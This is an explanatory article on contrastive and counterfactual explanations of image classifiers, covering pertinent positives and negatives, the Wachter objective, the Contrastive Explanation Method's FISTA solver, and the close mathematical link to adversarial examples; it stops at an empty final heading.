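# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

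## The question these explanations answer

An image classifier is a computer program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a handwritten digit as one of ten numerals, or a photograph as "horse" or "zebra". Contrastive and counterfactual explanations account for an assignment by comparing it with another the classifier could have made instead. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class and not that one?". A counterfactual image is a changed version of the input that the classifier assigns to a different class, so that a person can compare the two pictures. Developers use both to check whether a network has learned the features that define a class or only features that tend to accompany them.

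In an example from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a network labels a white-on-black handwritten digit as a 3. The network gives this label because certain white strokes are present and a short horizontal bar at the top of the digit is absent. The strokes are a pertinent positive, a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own for the classifier to keep its label. The bar is a pertinent negative, a minimal addition that would change the label, in this case to a 5.

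### Why this rather than that

The idea is older than neural networks. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton gives the example of a famine in India, which a local peasant may explain by the drought and a World Health Organization official by the government's failure to stock food. Both causes are real, but on Lipton's account the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, while the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries. The drought answers the first question, but not the second if neighbouring countries had a drought too. To explain why P rather than Q, one has to find a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. P and Q are usually called the fact and the foil.

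*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and brought the idea of contrastive explanation to the attention of computer scientists. One of its main findings is that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why the system chose beetle rather than spider, "It has six legs" is a complete answer, because spiders have eight. That answer doesn't explain why the system chose beetle rather than fly, because flies also have six legs. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles and flies differ only in their number of eyes.

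*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben doubts that all causal explanation is contrastive and thinks that, even if it were, traditional theories could account for it. Miller cites others who hold that people also ask plain why-questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind. The dispute matters less for classifiers, because they choose from a fixed list of labels and each label excludes the rest.

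Choosing a foil from the remaining classes is harder, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the choice as non-trivial even in ordinary classification tasks. A digit classifier has nine possible foils, and a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection has 999. A user who asks only "why a 3?" probably has a particular foil in mind without naming it. Reading the question as "why a 3 rather than anything else?" does not solve the problem, because a proper answer would have to list every cause.

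### Absent findings in medicine

The terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" come from medicine. In an example from Dhurandhar and colleagues, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills decides the diagnosis in favour of flu. Medical schools train students to use both present and absent findings. Loyola University Chicago's *Pertinent Positives and Negatives Instructions* have students list at least three possible diagnoses and, under each, the present and absent findings that bear on it. For a patient with chest pain, the sample answer under pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) lists relief on leaning forward as a positive and the lack of a friction rub as a negative. *Ten Practical Tips for a Successful Presentation*, written for infectious-disease doctors, recommends including key absent findings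 so that the audience can rank the possible diagnoses.

The term "pertinent negative" has slightly different meanings in medicine and in explanations of neural networks. A medical student lists a missing friction rub under pericarditis, the diagnosis it counts against. Dhurandhar and colleagues include missing sputum in the explanation of flu, the diagnosis it supports. In both cases the absence helps distinguish one diagnosis from another, but a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake whether it counts for or against the diagnosis it is listed under.

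Explaining an event by something that did not happen raises a problem, because indefinitely many things did not happen and something has to pick out the one that explains it. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, give the example of a houseplant that died because Daisy did not water it. The Queen did not water it either, and it would have lived if she had, yet nobody offers that as the explanation. They argue that the foil, the alternative we have in mind, picks out the relevant absence. Here the foil is a living plant in Daisy's house with Daisy looking after it as usual, and the watering missing from the actual course of events is hers. The same reasoning applies to images of digits. A 3 lacks countless marks that it might have had. If the foil is a 5, the missing mark that matters is the bar at the top; if the foil is an 8, it is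 the pair of strokes that would close the loops on the left.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expected pertinent negatives to be most useful between similar classes, such as flu and pneumonia. So many missing features distinguish a microwave oven from an airplane that a list of them would overwhelm the reader.

### Pictures as lists of numbers

Computing such explanations requires treating an image as the classifier does, as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 × 28 grey values, 784 in all. A colour photograph at the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each value. In the digit images, black is the no-information value, the pixel value that counts as "nothing there", and anything brighter is ink, but photographs have no obvious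 no-information value.

The network turns the pixel values into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images on which their scores tie for first place. Every counterfactual image lies across such a boundary from the original.

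The gradient of a class score is a list with one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value increased by a tiny amount. A computer can calculate the gradient for any standard neural network. Changing all the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient, recomputing it and repeating will usually move an image into that class.

The search may not end at a realistic image. Nearly all points in a 150,528-dimensional space look like television static. The natural-image manifold is the small part of the space whose points look like real images of the kind in question, and the gradient does not keep the search on it.

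### The objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search the form that most later methods adapt. Their concern was with people on the receiving end of automated decisions, and their standard example is a sentence: you were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000; if it had been £45,000, you would have been offered one. The applicant learns something usable without having to understand the model. To find such a statement they proposed to solve

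$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed input, $f$ the trained model and $y'$ the desired output. The model's weights stay fixed while $x'$ is adjusted. The squared term is a loss that shrinks to zero as the model's output for $x'$ approaches $y'$. The distance $d$ grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$, which keeps the change small. $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. In practice one solves for $x'$, checks whether the output is near enough to $y'$, and if not raises $\lambda$ and solves again. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

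For a classifier with many classes, a loss suited to class scores replaces the squared difference. Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, write the general version as

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\bigl(f(x'),y'\bigr) + C\,d(x,x')$$

with a weight $C$ on the distance instead of $\lambda$ on the loss. For any fixed setting the two are the same trade, with $C$ equal to $1/\lambda$.

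The choice of distance measure can change a counterfactual explanation substantially. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, then asked what changes would bring a given student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, and race held to one of its two valid codes, the answer was a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a very large drop in grades counted as a small change. After they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the answer became a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The network and the question were the same both times, but a reader would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two answers about which feature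 the network weighs most.

They themselves recommended adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). This measure tends to favour changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to put into words, whereas squared distance favours small changes spread over all of them. The division does not work on digit images without modification, because most pixels are black in more than half of the collection and so have a median absolute deviation of zero.

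### Four criteria that pull against each other

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) lists three properties that a counterfactual image should have. Validity means that the classifier gives the changed image the other label. Closeness means that the image differs from the original as little as possible, so that, for instance, the animal changes but the field behind it does not. Realism means that it looks like a real image. A fourth property, fidelity, means that the change is one the classifier relies on in general, not an accident of one image or of the method that made it.

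The objective above includes only validity and closeness, so an image can satisfy both without being realistic. An adversarial perturbation, for example, flips the classifier's decision with a change that people either cannot see or cannot interpret. Wachter and colleagues recognized this problem, arguing that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close, and that more research was needed before counterfactuals could be reliable for images.

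Realism is easy to achieve if the new image doesn't have to stay close to the original. If an unrelated photograph of a zebra replaces a photograph of a horse, the result is valid and perfectly realistic, but the viewer learns nothing about the horse. Augustin and colleagues criticised some earlier methods for coming near to this. Those methods used a generator, a model trained to produce realistic images, and their outputs had too little in common with the originals.

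An edited image that is kept too close to the original is not a valid counterfactual. In the same paper, Augustin and colleagues used an older image-editing method to try to turn a picture of a weasel into one of a guinea pig. With a low weight on distance, the classifier gave "guinea pig" a probability of 0.86. At ten times that weight, the probability was 0.05, so the picture was no longer a counterfactual.

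A failure of fidelity is the hardest to notice because the other three can still hold. Suppose that a classifier tells zebras from horses by the dry grass they stand on. The grass is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. A generator trained on many images of zebras will add stripes along with the grass. The label flips, the animal stays in place, and the picture is convincing, so the viewer wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on stripes. Augustin and colleagues had a related concern about generators that receive the target class as a separate input, because information about the class should come only from the classifier under study.

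Even a faithful counterfactual explains only part of a decision. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, but those for white students did not. Wachter and colleagues concluded more generally that a decision may still depend on a feature the counterfactual leaves unchanged, although a change in a feature is evidence that the decision depends on it.

The experiments repeatedly use three metrics, none of which measures fidelity. The flip rate, which measures validity, is the share of test images whose changed versions receive the other label. FID (Fréchet inception distance) is the distance between the statistics of a set of generated images and those of a set of real ones, and a lower value means more realism. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures closeness, using a neural network to compute a distance that approximates how different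 two images look to people.

### Heat maps, pertinent negatives and counterfactuals

The more familiar way to explain an image classification is a heat map, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the label. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared their explanations of digits with two such methods, LRP and LIME. LRP distributes the class score back through the network's layers to the pixels, while LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. On the 3, both methods coloured parts of the digit, but neither marked the place where a bar would have made it a 5. LRP treated the black background as neutral, and LIME, which works on whole segments of an image, marked most of the digit as relevant.

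Heat maps often include negative values, which mark pixels that count as evidence against the label, such as a stray curl that makes a 4 look slightly less like a 4. A pertinent negative is instead a feature whose absence supports the label, because its presence would have changed the label. One can also test a counterfactual image by feeding it back to the classifier and seeing whether the label changes. A heat map specifies no alternative class and provides no such test.

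Pertinent negatives and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that finding one is the same problem as finding the other. They describe a pertinent negative as the smallest change $\delta$ for which the classifier assigns $x+\delta$ to another class, with size measured by the sum of absolute changes. Finding $\delta$ is the same as finding the nearest counterfactual, $x' = x+\delta$, so any algorithm for finding counterfactuals can also find pertinent negatives.

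The equation holds if $\delta$ may be any change, but Dhurandhar and colleagues require a pertinent negative to only add to the image. For digits, this means it may lighten black pixels but may not erase ink. Every pertinent negative in this sense yields a counterfactual image, but not every counterfactual image comes from a pertinent negative. Adding one line turns a 4 into a 9, and that line is a pertinent negative. Erasing the strokes on the left of an 8 turns it into a 3, which is a counterfactual image even though nothing was missing from the 8. The restriction to additions justifies the explanation "it is a 4 because this line is absent". It also requires a no-information value to distinguish additions from removals.

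The choice of foil can differ as well. Someone looking for a counterfactual usually names the target class, while the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues picks whichever other class takes the smallest change to reach. They also ran it on a company's invoices, which a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the method returned a missing feature that would have made the risk high, because reaching high risk took a smaller change than reaching low risk. This explanation was correct, but it would not have told an accountant why the invoice was not classified as low risk.

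## Why the smallest change that flips a classifier is usually invisible

Four years before Wachter and colleagues proposed their objective as a way to explain decisions, another group had used nearly the same one to make neural networks fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it, the recipe is

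$$\min_{x'}\ c\,\|x-x'\|_2^2+\mathrm{loss}(x',y')\qquad\text{with every value of } x' \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

This is the general counterfactual objective with squared straight-line distance as $d$. The main addition is the limit on the values, which keeps each pixel within the valid range. Szegedy and colleagues also tuned the trade-off differently, by searching for the $c$ that gave the closest adversarial image. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label, which Wachter and colleagues called "a counterfactual by a different name".

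Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out the match for classifiers that are linear near the input. Suppose the score is $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where $w$ is the list of weights, and it has to rise by $m$ to reach the other class. The nearest input that does this, in straight-line distance, is

$$x' = x+\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

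so each value moves in proportion to its weight. The search of Wachter and colleagues approaches this point as the weight on distance shrinks to zero. DeepFool steps straight to it, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner lands on it with a suitable constant. Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on income, bail and credit records, though not on images. On the income and bail data, counterfactual methods and attacks of the same type ranked the features almost identically, with average rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00.

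### The arithmetic of dimension

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why the change is invisible using only a linear classifier. To raise the score as much as possible without moving any input value by more than $\varepsilon$, we raise every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Each value then adds $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight to the score. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $a$, the score rises by $\varepsilon a n$, so the total grows with the number of values even though no single value moves any further.

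Suppose a classifier's weights all have size 0.01 and an image's score must change by 5 to flip its class. If each value in the image changes by $\varepsilon$, a digit image with 784 values needs $784 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon = 5$, so each pixel must move by 0.64 of the range from black to white. Anyone would notice that, and many pixels don't have that much room to move. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0033, which is smaller than the 0.0039 gap between the 256 levels that an ordinary image file stores for each value.

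If every value in the photograph moved up or down at random by the same 0.0033, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.013 instead of 5. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one altered by a much fainter pattern whose signs all match those of its weights.

The comparison exaggerates the effect because it keeps every weight at 0.01 regardless of the number of inputs. Programmers usually start training from random weights whose typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. This keeps the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) roughly constant. For the digit classifier, that length is $0.01\times\sqrt{784}=0.28$. If the photograph classifier has a weight vector of the same length, each weight falls to 0.00072, and each value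 must move by 0.046 of its range, or about 12 grey levels. A change of that size might show as grain in a clear sky. Going from 784 to 150,528 values still reduces the required change by a factor of 14 (the square root of 192), compared with a factor of 192 in the first calculation.

Adding pixels need not have this effect. Enlarging the digit eightfold in each direction and copying it into three colour channels turns the 784 values into 150,528, with each original value appearing 192 times. A classifier that averaged the copies and then applied its old weights would need the same change of 0.64 as before. For the fixed-length version to give this enlarged digit the same score, some copies of a pixel must have positive weights and others negative. These mixed weights make the classifier sensitive to differences between neighbouring pixels, and the extra vulnerability comes from that sensitivity,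 since those differences carry no information about the digit.

The example is simplified, since real weights differ in size and a deep network is linear only within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly around an image. It found that the straight path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear regions, and tends to cross more of them than a path in a random direction.

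Even so, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument works. It moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. On GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label of an image. That is the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit file after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values. On digits they used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, and a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the test images wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier measured average changes of about 0.06 per value on digit networks and 0.0065 on the photograph classifier AlexNet. The ratio between these averages is about nine, not far from the 14 in the fixed-length calculation, although the networks and pictures differed in many ways besides size.

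### Larger images and real networks

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, at the start of training, the effect of a given small change per pixel grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This holds for most common network designs, almost regardless of their architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in direct proportion to the number of inputs because they did not allow for the weights shrinking as that number increases.

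The proof covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained ones. They enlarged the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying adjacent pixels, which added no new information. They then trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size and attacked them with changes of at most 0.08% of the pixel range. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size, but the gradients grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with them. Training the networks to resist attacks weakened this trend, and strong enough training removed it. The resistant networks behaved as if they first shrank each picture back to its original size, much like the classifier that averages the copies.

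Other researchers have looked for the cause in the geometry of pixel space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that when the images of a class spread widely enough across this space, any classifier will have adversarial examples close to most of them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that photographs do not spread out in this way. They argued that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so the images occupy an ever smaller part of the space and higher resolution should make classification easier. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection, that such proofs rely on most points of a high-dimensional blob lying next to its surface, and fail if natural images all sit near the middle.

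*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes it possible to see how much the theorem demands. It encloses the images of a class in a box aligned with the main directions in which they vary, and rewrites the bound of Shafahi and colleagues as

$$P \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\;e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within the allowed change, $\gamma$ is the average squared change allowed per value, and $\lambda$ increases as the box gets smaller. In high dimensions the bound is informative only if $\pi\gamma$ is at least about as large as $\lambda$. For a change of 12 grey levels in every value, $\pi\gamma$ is about 0.007. The geometric mean of the box's sides would then have to exceed 99% of the full pixel range, and photographs of one kind of object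 fill far less of the space than that. The theorem is sound, but the square-root growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured is the better guide for changes too faint to see.

The nearest image with a different label seldom looks like the class it is assigned to. Freiesleben (2020) explains why in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Training photographs of different classes lie far apart, and the classifier also assigns one of its few labels to every image that resembles nothing it was trained on. A differently labelled image close to a given photograph is therefore much more likely to be one of these unfamiliar images, whose labels are unreliable, than a picture of the other class.

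### How the choice of distance shapes the flaw

Three distances are common. L2 is straight-line distance, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Minimising L2 and minimising L∞ give the same answer when every weight has the same size, as in the example above, but different answers when the sizes differ. Suppose 1,500 of the 150,528 weights have size 0.1, the rest keep size 0.01, and the gap is still 5.

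| Distance minimised | Values with large weights | All other values |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | move 0.8 of a grey level | move 0.8 of a grey level |
| L2 | move 4.3 grey levels | move 0.4 of a grey level |
| L1 | about 50 move across their full range | do not move |

L∞ measures only the largest change, so changing every other value by the same amount doesn't increase the distance, and the smallest change that flips the classifier is a faint, uniform speckle that follows the signs of the gradient. Large changes add disproportionately to the L2 distance, which also spreads the change over the whole picture, but in proportion to the gradient. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same distance wherever it falls, so the smallest change moves the most influential values to their limit before altering any others. On a photograph this looks like a scatter of bright or oddly coloured pixels.

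Wachter and colleagues recommended a form of L1 distance and criticized the literature on attacks for using distances that lead to changes in many features. L1 is a good choice for income or exam scores, but for photographs it produces changes that are visible and still don't explain why the label changed. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite attacks that change a single pixel, which succeeded in most of the cases tested.

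A distance measure closer to human perception might not help either. As Freiesleben observes, adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so they would also be close under such a measure, and the search would still find them.

### Failed explanation or true report

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the signs of the weights, the error rate rose to 99%. A picture of those signs is not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. But a linear classifier is little more than its weights, so it would be hard to draw a more faithful picture of what this one responds to. People disagree about whether such a picture counts as an explanation.

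Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as evidence that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on naturally occurring pictures but fail on improbable inputs. On this view, a perturbation exposes a failure but does not explain why the network called the original photograph a horse.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label well, but people cannot understand them and a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

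In one experiment, researchers perturbed each image in a training set until a network changed its label, then filed the image under the new label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be filed under "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images. Although nearly every label would look wrong to a person, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate, reports that networks trained this way classified new, unaltered photographs well. The networks can only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so the perturbations that turn a dog into a "cat" must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

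*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the set that Ilyas and colleagues made. In one, they chose the new labels at random, so a picture's visible content was unrelated to its label. In the other, the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong class, and networks still learned the non-robust features. In a reverse experiment, they removed non-robust features from the training pictures. Networks trained on the resulting pictures resisted attacks better but were less accurate on natural images.

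If this account is right, a perturbation can meet the test of fidelity, because it shows features that the classifier relies on in general. An explanation showing only stripes and manes would then leave out part of what an ordinary classifier uses. An explanation that is both complete and readable would require changing the classifier first, for instance by training it to resist small perturbations.

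Later work qualifies this account. The features may be less alien than Ilyas and colleagues suppose. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* also reports experiments in which people guessed which label a machine had given to adversarial images, and for most of the images they were right well above chance. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial images use no feature of the data. It calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations carry real information across a whole training set, but any single perturbation could still be a bug.

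Browne and Swift accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically the same, but argue that counterfactuals explain because of what their numbers represent. "Your income was too low" explains a refused loan because the applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel tells us nothing about a building. They also reject the argument that adversarial images are not "possible worlds", since such images have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed.

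They would accept a counterfactual stated in terms of the network's internal features if those features matched human concepts. In their invented example, the network called a picture a building because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the network would have called the picture a car. They concede that networks may not have such features. Researchers have found a neuron that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

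Freiesleben thinks adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ by definition. An adversarial example must be misclassified to work as an attack, whereas a counterfactual may have the right label or the wrong one. In his example, a perfect image classifier would have no adversarial examples, but one could still look for the a picture nearest to a given 3 that it labels 9, and the result would be a picture of a 9. He adds that a counterfactual must be the closest input with another label, while an attacker needs only one that is close enough. If a loan applicant were given a merely close alternative that also happened to change her gender, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had affected the decision.

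For Freiesleben, a good explanation presents the closest differently labelled input in a form that a person can understand. If the purpose is to find faults in the model, a misclassified input will do, and may even be preferable. With an ordinary photograph classifier, being close conflicts with being understandable, because the closest differently labelled input usually differs from the original in ways nobody can see. He leaves open whether a better distance measure would resolve this, and is inclined to agree with Ilyas and colleagues that the problem comes from what the network has learned.

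Pawelczyk and colleagues end their comparison with open questions, including how a decision maker could distinguish an explanation from an attack. They focus on recourse, meaning changes that a person can make to get a better decision. By that standard, a good explanation is one the applicant can follow, but the standard has no obvious counterpart for a photograph of a horse. They also don't find that realism is enough to separate explanations from attacks. In their comparison, a counterfactual method that used a generator gave nearly the same results as an attack that used one.

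Much of the disagreement arises because people expect different things from an explanation. Ilyas and colleagues have the best evidence on what classifiers use, and Browne and Swift are right that a reader who cannot interpret a change learns very little from it. A developer who finds an invisible perturbation should treat its cause as uncertain. One simple check is to add the same perturbation to the same photograph and show it to a second network trained separately on similar data. If the second network also changes its label, the perturbation probably uses a pattern in the data. If only the first does, a blind spot in the first network's weights is more likely.

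## How the Contrastive Explanation Method finds present and absent features

Dhurandhar and colleagues used the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) to find the missing bar that separates a 3 from a 5. They acknowledge that it adapts the search attackers use to fool classifiers. One referee, in the paper's reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), also describes the mathematics of pertinent negatives as close to perturbation analysis. An ordinary attack can brighten some pixels and darken others, whereas CEM can only add to the image when looking for a pertinent negative and only remove from it when looking for a pertinent positive. It can also penalise results that do not resemble real digits.

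### The pertinent negative

Let $x$ be the image, $t$ the label that the network gives it, $s_i$ the network's score for class $i$, and $\delta$ the change. CEM looks for the $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,f_{\text{neg}}(\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where

$$f_{\text{neg}}(\delta)=\max\Bigl\{s_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Bigr\}$$

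The function $f_{\text{neg}}$ is a hinge loss that falls as the rival class's score rises relative to the original class's, then levels off. *CEM MNIST.ipynb*, a worked example for the AIX360 software toolkit, lists a network's scores for one handwritten 3: 19.4 for "3", 14.4 for "5" and 1.0 for the next class, "9". Before any change, the hinge loss is 19.4 − 14.4 = 5.0. Adding ink that raises the score for "5" or lowers the score for "3" reduces the loss. The user doesn't have to name the foil, because the formula always compares the original class with its highest-scoring rival.

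The confidence margin $\kappa$ sets where the loss stops falling. At $\kappa=0$, it stops when the two classes tie, so adding more ink doesn't lower it further. At $\kappa=2$, it keeps falling until "5" leads by 2 points, which makes the classification more decisive but requires a larger change to the image. The margin has to suit the scale of the scores. The software company Seldon distributes a widely used version of CEM, and its documentation, Seldon's *CEM*, defines $\kappa$ on probabilities instead of logits, a scale on which no image could reach a margin of 1.

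The two penalties on the size of $\delta$, L1 with weight $\beta$ and squared L2, together make up what statisticians call an elastic net.

The last term measures realism. $\mathrm{AE}$ is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on digits rebuilds digits well and unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large difference between the changed image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is off the natural-image manifold. The weight $\gamma$ controls how much the term counts. It can be set to zero when there is too little data to train an autoencoder.

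Finally, $\delta$ may brighten pixels but never darken them.

### The pertinent positive

Here the search needs a small part of the image that receives the original label by itself. With $r$ for the part that remains, CEM solves

$$\min_{r}\ c\,f_{\text{pos}}(r)+\beta\|r\|_1+\|r\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|r-\mathrm{AE}(r)\|_2^2$$

with

$$f_{\text{pos}}(r)=\max\Bigl\{\max_{i\neq t}s_i(r)-s_t(r),\ -\kappa\Bigr\}$$

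For a pertinent positive, the hinge loss penalises any rival class that scores higher than the original class. The size penalties apply to the ink that remains, so they push the search to remove as much as it can. Each pixel of $r$ can hold any amount of ink up to what the original had there, so a pertinent positive can be a faint version of some strokes instead of a subset of them at full strength.

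The autoencoder term works against the size penalties. The autoencoder learned from whole digits, so it rebuilds whole digits best, and a higher $\gamma$ makes the pertinent positive look more complete. Some strokes in a readable pertinent positive may be there only because of the autoencoder term, and the classifier would keep its label without them. A developer can check for such strokes by running the search again with $\gamma=0$.

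### Four pixels through the solver

The L1 penalty has a sharp corner at zero, and ordinary gradient descent handles it badly, leaving many pixels with tiny changes instead of none. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore use projected FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm with an added step that enforces the rule on additions or removals. Let $g$ be the objective without its L1 term and $\alpha_k$ the step size. For a pertinent negative, each round computes

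$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi\bigl[S_\beta\bigl(y^{k}-\alpha_k\nabla g(y^{k})\bigr)\bigr],\qquad y^{k+1}=\Pi\Bigl[\delta^{k+1}+\tfrac{k}{k+3}\bigl(\delta^{k+1}-\delta^{k}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The solver first adjusts the change to each pixel by a small step against the gradient. The soft threshold $S_\beta$ then shrinks each change by $\beta$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is at most $\beta$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any forbidden value to the nearest permitted one.

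The table follows four pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with $\beta=0.1$.

| Pixel in the original | Change after gradient step | After soft threshold | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Black (0) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| White (1) | −0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Light grey (0.7) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The threshold removes the change of 0.08 because it is too small. Darkening the white pixel would have helped flip the label, but the method does not allow deletion here, so the projection cancels that change. The light grey pixel can gain at most 0.30, which makes it fully white.

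The variable $y$ adds momentum, which usually lets the solver reach a solution in fewer rounds. If the change of 0.25 was 0.15 one round earlier, it grew by 0.10. In round 7, the solver adds 7/10 of that growth to the current change and computes the next gradient at 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.32.

The L1 weight $\beta$ has a stronger effect in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* than in standard FISTA, which multiplies the weight by the step size to get the threshold. With a weight of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the standard threshold would be 0.001. Seldon's code instead subtracts the full 0.1 in every round, which corresponds to an L1 weight of 10 in standard FISTA. A pixel that starts unchanged therefore stays unchanged unless it gains more than a tenth of the full brightness range in a single round, which requires a gradient above 10. By round 750 of 1,000, the step size has shrunk by half,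 so the gradient must exceed 20.

The weight $c$ on the hinge loss makes up for this. Dhurandhar and colleagues start it at 0.1 and run the solver nine times, for 1,000 rounds each. If the label condition never holds during a run, they multiply $c$ by 10. If it does hold, they lower $c$ to look for a smaller change. In Seldon's code, if the runs at 0.1 and 1 fail and the run at 10 succeeds, the next run uses 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10. One explanation takes 9,000 rounds for the pertinent negative and 9,000 for the pertinent positive. Dhurandhar and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.1, $\gamma$ to either 0 or 100, and the initial step size to 0.01.

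From all the runs, the code returns the valid candidate with the smallest elastic-net penalty. The reconstruction error guides the search but does not affect this final choice. If two candidates both change the label, the code returns the one with the smaller penalty, even if the other looks more like a digit.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

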